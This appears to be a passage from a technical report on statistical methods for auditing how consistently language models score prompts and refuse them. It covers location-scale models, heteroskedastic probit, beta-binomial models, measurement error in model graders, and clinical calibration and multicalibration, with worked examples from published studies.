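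Conclusions about spread are more likely to change. Suppose answers about children average 400 words with a standard deviation of 80, and other answers average 200 with a standard deviation of 40. The first group varies twice as much as the second in words, but about the same amount on the log scale, because both standard deviations are 20% of the mean. Auditors have to decide which comparison matters. They can also use a skewed distribution instead of a bell curve. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of physical activity in people with lung disease, does this and converts the results back to standard deviations for easier comparison.

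A good general check is to simulate data from the fitted statistical model and compare them with the real scores. This would catch a language model that scores a question 30 on half its runs and 90 on the other half. The standard deviation is 30, but a bell curve with that spread would put many scores near the average of 60, where there are none. The language model is switching between two decisions, so methods for categorical data suit it better.

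### When a wrong average looks like spread

Errors in the location equation can make answers look more erratic than they are. Jeanselme and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Suppose the true equation is score = βx + ε, and the fitted coefficient is too high by δ. What is left over is ε − δx, so its variance is:

variance of ε + δ² × variance of x

The second part can't be negative, so the mistake can only add to the apparent spread. Suppose a question has two wordings, and the scores for each have a variance of 4, but one wording scores 10 points higher on average. If an auditor runs both equally often and treats them as one prompt, the difference adds 25 to the variance. The standard deviation then appears to be 5.4, although it is 2 for each wording.

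In simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues, leaving a relevant feature out of the location equation biased the estimates of spread, while leaving one out of the scale equation made the estimated effects on the average less precise but didn't bias them. Adding irrelevant features did little harm, although fitting took more than 50% longer. An auditor who is unsure about a feature should therefore include it in both equations.

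Repeating exactly the same prompt avoids most of this problem, because υ_i absorbs any error in the prompt's predicted average. The risk returns if something else changes between runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, warns that changes to a model over time can look like noise. Auditors should record the date of each run, plot the residuals against the date, and add the date to the location equation if the plot shows a trend.

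*How am I doing?* (Whitaker, Okifuji and Deboeck, 2026) applied a similar adjustment to a week of pain ratings from 310 people with fibromyalgia. Allowing each patient their own trend reduced the typical within-person variance only from 0.86 to 0.83, so steady trends explained little of the variation.

Measurement error also inflates the within-person variance, as Blozis (2022) points out in *A Latent Variable Mixed-Effects Location Scale Model*. An inconsistent grader similarly inflates the within-prompt variance of a language model. If regrading the same saved answers gives a variance of 1 and the total within-prompt variance is 4, only about 3 comes from the model under test.

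### Too few prompts or repeats

Whitaker and colleagues warn that the software may fail to reach a solution with small datasets, such as 20 people with five observations each. Even if it reaches one, the estimate of σ_ω may be too high. *Latent Coherence* describes the same problem with another measure, whose estimate is biased upwards when the true value is close to zero because it can't go below zero. An auditor can check for this bias by simulating equally steady prompts, with the same numbers of prompts and runs as in the real test, and seeing how large the estimated σ_ω is.

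More repeats won't make up for having very few prompts. With only four wordings, Kishore's estimate of the variance between them was 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

A few unusual prompts can distort the results too. *Detecting influential subjects in intensive longitudinal data using mixed-effects location scale models* notes that survey participants who give the same answer to everything can distort the estimate of how much people differ in variability. In an audit, prompts that trigger a safety filter could have this effect if the filter always returns the same message. It makes sense to fit the model with and without such prompts and report both results.

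### Where researchers have used these models

Psychologists use location-scale models to study how moods, symptoms and behaviour fluctuate. In the fibromyalgia study, the variance in patients' pain was about 10% higher for each point their fatigue rose above their own average. *Intra-Individual Variability in Children's Self-Regulation in Kindergarten Classrooms* found that 82% of the variance in children's attention control came from differences between observations of the same child.

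Ecologists also use these models. *Double-hierarchical location-scale model (Model 3)* analyses the body condition of 4,737 chicks from 2,873 nests. The nests averaged fewer than two chicks each, so a standard deviation for each nest would be almost meaningless, but the model could still estimate how much the nests differed in spread. Nests with healthier chicks tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.46), and the model predicted the data much better than one with a constant spread.

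No published audit seems to have used a mixed-effects location-scale model to find where a language model's answers vary. The closest example may be *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), which fits a beta regression with a separate equation for precision. But that equation contains only a constant, so the paper doesn't test whether some kinds of input produce more spread than others.

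The method seems worth trying, since it needs only repeated runs and a description of each prompt. The main doubt is that language models may not fit its assumptions. People's moods nearly always vary a little, but for many prompts a language model may give exactly the same score on every run. The log variance for those prompts has no lower limit, so a bell curve for ω_i would describe them badly.

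## Why yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals need a different model

Two kinds of question can have the same average urgency score but different spreads, so a location-scale model can estimate the average and the spread separately. For refusals, the average determines the spread, because a prompt with refusal rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). If a model refuses a prompt 84% of the time, the variance is 0.13 and two runs disagree 27% of the time, whatever the prompt is about. A regression that predicts the refusal rate therefore also predicts the variance, and a second equation for the spread would be redundant.

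For a single prompt, "erratic" seems to mean only that the refusal rate is close to one half. Political scientists and economists have tried to learn more from yes-or-no data by assuming that a hidden score underlies each decision. An auditor can also look at how refusal rates vary across the prompts in a region. This requires fewer assumptions and suits an audit better.

### A hidden score behind each refusal

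Suppose the model computes a hidden score on each run for how objectionable the request is, and refuses if the score is above zero. Suppose also that the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve across runs, with mean m and standard deviation s. The refusal rate is then Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

The refusal rate is Φ(1), or 84%, both when m = 2 and s = 2 and when m = 1 and s = 1. The average score is farther from the threshold in the first case, but the scores also vary more. Repeating the prompt can't distinguish these cases, because the refusal rate depends only on the ratio of m to s.

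Temperature has the same effect when a single token decides whether the model refuses. If the score for "Sorry" is d higher than the score for "Sure", and these are the only options, the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. Doubling both d and T leaves this probability unchanged. An auditor normally runs every prompt at the same temperature, so the prompts differ only in d, and "erratic" means "close to the threshold". But models that reason at length before deciding could plausibly have more scatter on some prompts than on others.

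The distinction between m and s matters when something shifts the scores. Suppose a developer adds an instruction that raises the hidden score by 1 on every prompt. The refusal rate rises from 84% to Φ(3/2), or 93%, on the prompt with scattered scores, and to Φ(2), or 98%, on the steadier one. The same increase in score changes the refusal rate less where the scores are more scattered, which lets a regression estimate the spread.

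### Heteroskedastic probit

Probit is a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the function Φ, and "heteroskedastic" means having unequal spread. A heteroskedastic probit model combines the two:

probability of refusal = Φ[(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) / exp(γz)]

The top line predicts the mean of the hidden score from features x, such as the user's stated purpose. The bottom line predicts its standard deviation from features z, such as whether the request involves copyright. The model belongs to a wider family called heterogeneous choice models, which includes versions with a different curve or several ordered outcomes. Sarrias (2023) explains in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* that the bottom line can't contain a constant. A constant could double every standard deviation, and if the β coefficients doubled too, no probability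 would change. The model therefore estimates only one group's standard deviation relative to another's.

Comparing the spread of hidden scores between groups requires an assumption. Suppose a cautionary instruction raises refusals from 84% to 98% on ordinary requests but only from 84% to 93% on copyright requests. The hidden scores may be twice as spread out for copyright requests, or the instruction may be half as effective there. Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, shows that these explanations cannot be separated if the instruction is the only feature in the model and its effect can differ between groups. With several features, the analyst can estimate the difference in spread by assuming that at least one feature has the same effect on the hidden score in both groups. A difference in spread alone would shrink the apparent effects of all the features by the same proportion.

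The answer can depend heavily on which effects the analyst holds equal. In one of Tutz's examples, a survey asked whether sport was important in people's lives. When the effect of marital status could differ between men and women, the estimated spread was 1.11 times as large for women as for men, and the difference was not significant. When Tutz held that effect equal too, the ratio rose to 1.62 and was highly significant. Carlson (2019), in *Parametric Identification of Multiplicative Exponential Heteroscedasticity*, adds that the conditions researchers usually rely on aren't always enough to determine the coefficients, so an auditor should check whether they are enough for the exact model they plan to fit.

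Ignoring unequal spread in a yes-or-no model distorts the coefficients as well as their error bars. Williams (2010), in *Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm*, gives an example in which every feature affects the hidden score twice as strongly in one group as in the other, but the spread in that group is three times as large. An ordinary regression would estimate that group's effects as only two-thirds the size of the other group's, making the stronger effects look weaker.

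A well-known dataset on the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. In Sarrias's analysis, the coefficient for each published article was 0.074 for men's chances of promotion and 0.034 for women's. Women may have received less credit for their articles. The sociologist Paul Allison suggested in 1999 that unmeasured factors might instead make women's careers more variable. Tutz points out that promotion committees may also have had more definite opinions about men, which would produce exactly the same formula as a difference in spread without assuming a hidden score.

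An auditor would have the same difficulty with a language model. The same data can fit equally well with the model's hidden scores being more scattered on copyright requests or with the model responding less to everything else in those requests.

### How reliable the estimates are

Keele and Park (2006) make this objection more generally in *Difficult Choices*. For a yes-or-no outcome, a heteroskedastic probit is mathematically identical to an ordinary probit with constant spread and a curved equation for the mean. The apparent model of the variance is therefore a more complicated model of the mean.

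They also tested the method on simulated data. With 1,000 observations and exactly the right features in both equations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. When they replaced one feature in the equation for the mean with a close substitute (a correlation of 0.9), all the estimates, including those for spread, were 61% to 70% too small, and the intervals never contained the true value. The same substitution in an ordinary probit, with data of constant spread, made the estimates 8% to 19% too small.

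These simulations are probably harsher than a typical audit. If the features had a standard deviation of 1, the hidden spread often differed between observations by a factor of 50 or more. But an auditor will rarely know all the features that affect refusals, and the results give little reason to trust the method when some are missing.

Keele and Park also reanalysed a 1995 study by Michael Alvarez and John Brehm, which used the method to look for ambivalence about abortion. Across seven survey questions, features in the equation for spread were significant 22 times. When Keele and Park recalculated the standard errors by refitting the models to random resamples of the data, that number fell to 14 in their table (13 in their text). Resampling is easy to do in an audit, but it corrects the error bars, not the bias. Auditors should resample whole prompts with all their runs, because runs on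 the same prompt are related.

### What a third label adds

Larsen's labels of refuse, partial and comply contain more information than refused or not refused. Suppose the model refuses if the hidden score is above 0, gives a partial answer if it is between −1 and 0, and complies if it is below −1. The two earlier prompts now look different:

| Hidden score | Refuse | Partial | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
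| m = 2, s = 2 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| m = 1, s = 1 | 84% | 14% | 2% |

The prompt with scattered scores gets more full compliance and fewer partial answers. If both thresholds are fixed, an auditor can calculate m and s from the three percentages, in units of the gap between the thresholds.

Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016) apply this method in *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments* to school tests where only the number of pupils at each level, such as "basic" or "proficient", is known. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of each school's scores by assuming that the thresholds are the same for every school and that some rescaling of the scores would give every school a bell curve. In simulations, the estimates were unbiased except when groups were small.

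Small groups are a serious problem for audits because each prompt's runs form a very small group. The prompt with m = 1 and s = 1 has a 63% chance of never getting full compliance in 20 runs, in which case its estimated spread is zero. Shear and Reardon (2019), in *Using Pooled Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Improve Small-Sample Estimates*, found that combining data reduces the bias and error in estimates from small groups. An auditor could similarly estimate one spread for a whole region, but would need to give each prompt its own mean so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for scatter between runs.

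The assumption of shared thresholds is also doubtful for refusals. *Heteroskedasticity, extremity, and moderation in heterogeneous choice models* (Glasgow, 2008) shows that in yes-or-no data, closeness to the threshold can often produce the same results as a larger spread. With ordered labels, a preference for the extreme categories can also produce the same results as a larger spread. Suppose a developer has trained a model to avoid partial answers on one topic, and it refuses 84% of the time, partly answers 3% and complies 13%. The method would report a spread of about 7.6, although the model may only be avoiding the middle option.

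Glasgow proposes an extension that can distinguish these explanations in ordered data. But with three labels, a single prompt gives only two independent percentages, and the basic model uses both to calculate m and s. It therefore fits almost any result perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the hidden score exists. In Keele and Park's simulations with four ordered categories, the confidence intervals were good when the model was exactly right, but a slightly wrong feature in the equation for the mean biased the estimates about as badly as with two categories.

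### Splitting the variance without a hidden score

Across a region, as the three models that each refuse 90% of prompts showed, the average refusal rate, μ, fixes only the total variance. The intraclass correlation, ρ, determines how that total splits:

within-prompt variance = (1 − ρ) × μ(1 − μ)

between-prompt variance = ρ × μ(1 − μ)

A region therefore has two separate quantities to estimate, μ and ρ, much as numeric scores have a location and a scale. At a given average refusal rate, a lower ρ means repeated runs disagree more often. So for a region, though not for a single prompt, "erratic" means more than "close to the threshold".

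To estimate the within-prompt variance, the auditor runs each prompt R times, finds the share of runs refused, p̂, and calculates p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1). On its own, p̂(1 − p̂) is too low on average because p̂ comes from the same few runs, and the factor R/(R − 1) removes this bias. If a model refuses four times out of five, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2. This is also half the share of pairs of runs that disagree, since four of the ten pairs contain one refusal and one other answer. The auditor averages these estimates over all the prompts.

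The refusal shares of different prompts vary partly by chance, so their variance overstates the real differences between prompts. Subtracting the average within-prompt variance divided by R, the number of runs per prompt, corrects this. Suppose each prompt is run five times, the shares have a variance of 0.07 across prompts, and the average within-prompt variance is 0.05. The between-prompt variance is then 0.07 − 0.05/5 = 0.06, and the intraclass correlation is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.05), or about 0.55.

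### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) used these estimators on programming problems, where an automatic judge decides whether a solution passes. They gave 99 recent problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation was 0.744 over the 14 models with comparable settings.

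Four of the models show how the measures differ. The figures are for the more detailed version of the prompt:

| Model | Average pass rate | Within-prompt variance | Chance that two runs disagree | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.042 | 8% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 17% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 8% | 0.66 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 2% | 0.95 |

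Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed almost the same share of problems, but two runs on the same problem had different outcomes about twice as often for Gemini.

The intraclass correlation can mislead if the averages differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as consistent from run to run as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its intraclass correlation was much lower because it passed most problems, which left less variation from one problem to another. An auditor comparing regions should therefore report the intraclass correlation together with the average and the chance that two runs disagree.

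### What repetition can and cannot buy

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether repeated runs make a benchmark score more precise. If the N problems are a sample from a larger population, the variance of the average score is:

(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / R) / N

More runs reduce only the within-prompt part of the uncertainty. Compared with a single run, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by at most 23% for any of the 14 models. Adding new problems helps more, unless they are expensive to produce. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much.

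Treating all 495 runs as independent makes the error bar about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for estimating performance on the same 99 problems. With suitable error bars, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

An audit also has to separate the two kinds of variance, and two or three runs per problem are enough to do this roughly. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation from two runs on half the problems and compared it with the other half, the average error was about 0.10. With five runs, the error was still 0.08, mostly because the two halves contained different problems.

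The exact figures may not carry over to refusals, because the temperature was low and most problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. A higher temperature or more borderline prompts would leave more of the variance within prompts and make repeating each prompt more useful.

### The beta-binomial model

The calculations so far give one average and one intraclass correlation for each region. A regression that estimates them from several features at once needs a distribution for the refusal rates themselves. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. If each prompt's refusal rate comes from this distribution and its runs are independent, the number of refusals follows a beta-binomial distribution with:

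μ = α / (α + β)

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

When α and β are both below 1, most prompts have refusal rates close to 0 or 1. When both are well above 1, the rates cluster around the average. Consider two regions with an average refusal rate of 90%:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, ρ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| α and β | 0.225 and 0.025 | 3.6 and 0.4 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 3.6% | 14.4% |
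| Prompts refused on all five runs | 86% | 69% |
| Prompts that flip within five runs | 7% | 30% |

To test for such a difference, an auditor can give each quantity its own equation:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁ × copyright

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = δ₀ + δ₁ × copyright

Here "copyright" is 1 for copyright requests and 0 for others. The logarithms keep μ and ρ between 0 and 1. If β₁ is 0 and δ₁ is negative, the AI model refuses copyright requests as often as others on average, but its decisions on each copyright request are less consistent. An auditor with three labels can fit the statistical model twice, once for refused or not and once for complied or not, which uses all the labels without assuming a hidden score.

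Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate beta-binomial model to each language model but didn't let the intraclass correlation, ρ, vary with the kind of problem. Their results suggest that an auditor would need many prompts to estimate that variation. Even with 99 problems and five runs of each, the 95% interval for a model's ρ was typically about 0.2 wide, so a difference of 0.1 between two regions with that much data each would be very hard to detect.

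The beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. Model C has two distinct groups of prompts, 80 that it always refuses and 20 that it refuses half the time. A beta-binomial model with the same μ and ρ predicts that 1.9% of prompts will get no refusals in five runs, while the true figure is 0.6%. Comparing the predicted and actual numbers of prompts with zero, one, two and more refusals would help reveal such a mismatch.

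In Zhou and colleagues' data, the fitted beta-binomial model predicted what share of problems in a separate half of the test would pass on all five runs, with an average error of 7.9 percentage points. Assuming that both halves would have the same share gave an average error of 7.7 points. The model is therefore more useful for summarising and comparing regions than for improving predictions about new prompts.

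### When the correct label is also unknown

Anyone can see whether a model refused, but when a language model grades answers, it may be unclear whether its judgement is right. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched the reference answers. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts at temperature 0.7, giving 52,500 judgements in total.

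On the part of the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation, ρ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Zhang and Martinez calculated it separately for right and wrong answers, so it measures how strongly the graders' mistakes depended on the particular answer. For estimating error rates, n judgements of one answer give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. Ten judgements were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and no number of repeats would be equivalent to more than two.

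A simpler method assumes that repeated judgements are independent once the true label is fixed. If a grader wrongly accepts an answer ten times out of ten, this method will almost certainly classify the answer as right. It underestimated the graders' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

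Zhang and Martinez replaced the simple method with two beta-binomial distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, which share a single ρ. The new intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 31 of the 35 combinations where the grader accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. With the true labels hidden, this model generally needs at least five judgements per answer, while two runs per prompt are enough to estimate μ and ρ for refusals. The two-distribution model also performs poorly when judgements are very highly correlated. In simulations with an intraclass correlation of 0.9 and ten judgements per answer, its intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time.

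The researchers also asked the graders to rate each question's difficulty, hoping to explain why they consistently made mistakes on some answers. Among answers with the same true label, the ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation, and less than 15% for four of the six models they could compare. Prompts with the same description may likewise have very different refusal rates, so auditors should keep ρ in the model even after adding features that predict the average refusal rate.

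## How clinical researchers check calibration in patient subgroups

A medical model that predicts risk well on average can still be badly wrong for some groups of patients. Clinical researchers look for these groups by checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of a heart attack, about 10 of them should have one. Researchers use these checks to find wrong scores rather than scores that change between runs, but erratic scores sometimes show up in the results too.

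A model can discriminate well, giving higher scores to the patients who go on to have the event, and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of cardiovascular risk that discriminate almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206. Yet *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

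### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the overall event rate | Calibration intercept |
| Weak | The scores are also neither too extreme nor too moderate | Calibration slope |
| Moderate | Of the patients who score 10%, 10% have the event, and so on for every score | Calibration curve |
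| Strong | The same is true for every combination of patient characteristics | None in practice ("utopic") |

The intercept, a, and slope, b, come from a regression of the outcomes on the scores:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the score

The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the scores are too extreme, with high-risk patients scored too high and low-risk patients too low. A higher slope means the scores are too moderate. The ideal intercept is 0, and researchers usually fix the slope at 1 when they use the intercept to check mean calibration. The calibration curve plots the share of patients who have the event against their score, and should follow the diagonal. It can deviate from the diagonal even when the intercept is close to 0 and the slope is close to 1.

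A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), Liou, Scott and colleagues found an intercept of −1.17. A score of 50% has log odds of 0, so the actual log odds at that score are −1.17, which is a risk of 24%. Liou and colleagues interpret the sign this way in their discussion, as do Van Calster and colleagues, but they give the opposite rule in their methods.

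Calibration ratios are also easy to misread because papers define them in opposite ways. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* divides expected events by observed events, so a value above 1 means the model overestimates risk. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* divides observed events by expected events, so a value above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

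### What calibration can reveal about erratic scores

Suppose every patient in a group has a true risk of 0.3, and a model scores each of them 0.1 or 0.5 at random. The average score is 0.3 and 30% of the patients have the event, so mean calibration is perfect. But the event rate is 30% at both scores, so the calibration curve is flat and the calibration slope is 0.

When true risks differ between patients, noise in the scores usually gives a calibration slope between 0 and 1. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 0.2 and half 0.4, and each score is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low. Everyone who scores 0.1 has a true risk of 0.2, everyone who scores 0.5 has a true risk of 0.4, and those who score 0.3 are an even mix. The event rates for scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore 20%, 30% and 40%. The slope is about 0.45, and mean calibration is again perfect.

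A low slope doesn't prove that a model is erratic, because steady errors can produce the same curve. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It was a logistic regression, which always gives the same score for the same patient data, so randomness between runs can't explain the slope. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. (Rebuilding such a model from other data could change its scores, which is a separate question.)

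Good calibration doesn't prove that a model is steady. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half 0.5, and a blood test shows which group each patient is in. A model uses the test on half of its runs and gives the correct risk, but on the other half it runs without it and gives everyone 0.3. Each score matches the event rate among the patients who receive it, so the calibration curve follows the diagonal exactly. Yet the same patient can score 0.5 on one run and 0.3 on the next.

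If a language model states risks, an auditor can investigate a low calibration slope by running each case several times and averaging the scores. Averaging will raise the slope if random noise lowered it, and will change nothing if the scores are steady across runs.

### Choosing subgroups and sample sizes

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends evaluating performance in key subgroups. Researchers usually name these groups in advance, by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Performance can also vary between hospitals and regions, because their patients and care differ. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) provide a separate checklist for studies that combine data from several places, in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

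Researchers can check for regional differences by building the model on all regions but one, testing it on the region left out, and repeating this for each region. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes a covid model built from 74,944 patients in nine UK regions. When tested this way, the model's AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77.

Small subgroups give unreliable results. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated covid model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a score of 90%, the calibration curves showed event rates from about 60% to 100%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a calibration curve. If 5% of patients have the event, each subgroup would need 4,000 patients.

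Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that estimating the covid model's slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide takes 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. An auditor who wants that precision in each of ten separate but similar subgroups would need about 9,500 patients.

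A fixed error limit can mislead if it ignores sample size. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, flagged groups whose average score was more than 2 percentage points from the observed death rate. The gap was 2.4 points for 895 Black patients, and 3.0 points in the other direction for 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. If 10% of patients die, chance alone could push a well-calibrated group past the limit about 5% of the time with 900 patients, but about a third of the time with 200. The study also did not adjust for the number of groups tested.

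### A malnutrition model in five hospitals

Since 2020, five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system have used a machine learning model to decide which patients a dietitian should see first. Liou and colleagues compared its scores with the dietitians' diagnoses for 49,652 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022. The model discriminated fairly well (0.81 on a measure similar to AUC), but it overestimated risk, and by different amounts in different groups:

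| Group | Intercept | Slope | Implied rate of malnutrition at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | −1.17 | 1.29 | 24% |
| Black patients | −1.07 | 1.43 | 26% |
| Men | −0.88 | 1.40 | 29% |
| Women | −1.49 | 1.42 | 18% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the one between men and women was much larger than the one between Black and White patients. The model also overestimated risk more for patients with commercial insurance than for those on the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Calibration was similar across hospital types, except that tertiary acute care centres had a more extreme intercept.

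Some of the overestimation may come from the study's method. The model produced a new score each day, and Liou and colleagues used each patient's highest score. If scores fluctuate, the highest will tend to be too high even when the daily scores are right on average. The study also included only patients whom a dietitian had assessed, and the model influenced which patients were assessed.

Liou and colleagues then corrected the scores by re-estimating a and b, and tested the corrected scores on 17,278 patients admitted in 2023. The intercept was 0 for men and −0.11 for women. They presumably fitted a separate correction for each group, because a single one would have left most of the original gap between men and women.

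Correcting the scores improved calibration but reduced the share of malnourished patients the model flagged from 75% to 35%, and to 27% among women. The corrected scores were generally lower, so fewer patients reached the hospitals' old thresholds of 0.44 to 0.58. Liou and colleagues expect lower thresholds to help. *Against reflexive recalibration* more broadly criticizes studies that correct a group's scores without asking why the scores were wrong.

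### Two established scores in over a million people each

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tested one widely used score for cardiovascular disease and another for bone fractures. Both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Each subgroup had at least 5,000 people, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026). Barda and colleagues fitted their correction for the subgroup miscalibration on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

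Tseng and colleagues describe the correction as a loop that compares each subgroup's average score with its event rate, shifts that subgroup's scores by the difference if it exceeds a chosen tolerance, and repeats until every subgroup is within the tolerance. The variance of mean calibration across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

This is strong evidence that a simple correction can remove average errors in known subgroups, at least within the same population. The correction would not detect patients whom a model randomly scores either 0.1 or 0.5, because their average score is already right.

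### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks each range of scores within each group. The groups can overlap, so one patient may count as a woman, as a Black patient and as a Black woman. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Each combination of a group and a bin is a cell.
2. In every cell with more than a minimum share of patients, γ, subtract the average score from the event rate.
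3. If the gap is larger than a tolerance, α, in either direction, add it to every score in the cell.
4. Assign the patients to bins again and repeat until no gap exceeds α.

For example, if women in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 score 0.35 on average and 29% of them have the event, the algorithm subtracts 0.06 from their scores. This may disturb the calibration of another group that includes some of these women, so the algorithm has to check every cell again. The process eventually ends, because correcting a gap of g reduces the average squared error in that cell by g². If a model gave some patients scores of 0.1 or 0.5 at random, the algorithm would move both scores to 0.3 and remove the noise.

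Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, applied this method to models that predict whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital, with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.001. In each of 100 trials, they trained on a random half of the visits and tested on the other half. The table gives the average calibration error, or gap between scores and outcomes, across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender:

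| Hospital | No correction | Correcting for each trait separately | Correcting for combinations of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combinations worked best and barely changed the AUC. But the remaining errors are much larger than the tolerance of 0.01, which the algorithm enforces only on its training data. At Boston Children's, 0.1% of the training half is about 11 visits. With an admission rate of 16%, the rate in a group that small has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so predictions that match it to within one point may still be far off for new patients.

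Small groups also inflate the measured error, because chance differences in either direction add to it. American Indian or Alaska Native men made up 0.1% of Beth Israel visits, or about 80 in each test. The model's calibration error for them fell from 0.119 to 0.097, but the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.033 to 0.159. With 80 visits spread over several bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of about 0.1.

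### Extending calibration from averages to spread

*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to predictions of variance. This is harder because a group's variance isn't always the average of its subgroups' variances. Suppose one kind of patient never has the event and another always does. The variance is 0 for each kind, but 0.25 for an equal mix of the two. A model that correctly predicted a variance of 0 for every patient would fail a check against the variance of the mixed group.

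The problem disappears if the patients in a cell all have the same mean, since their pooled variance is then the average of their individual variances. Jung and colleagues therefore compare only patients with the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance. Their algorithm alternates between the two predictions:

1. Calibrate the predicted means in every group.
2. Treat each squared error, (outcome − predicted mean)², as a new outcome, and calibrate the predicted variances against it.
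3. Check the means again among patients who share both predictions. If any are wrong, correct them and return to step 2.

They prove that this ends after a few rounds and that the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

Like a location-scale model, this method predicts both the average and the spread, but it doesn't assume a bell curve or a particular equation for the variance. Its prediction intervals are therefore wide. If a language model's urgency scores for a kind of question have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, the 95% interval is 60 ± 6/√0.05, or about 33 to 87. Assuming a bell curve would give 48 to 72. For yes-or-no outcomes the method adds nothing, because the mean already determines the variance.

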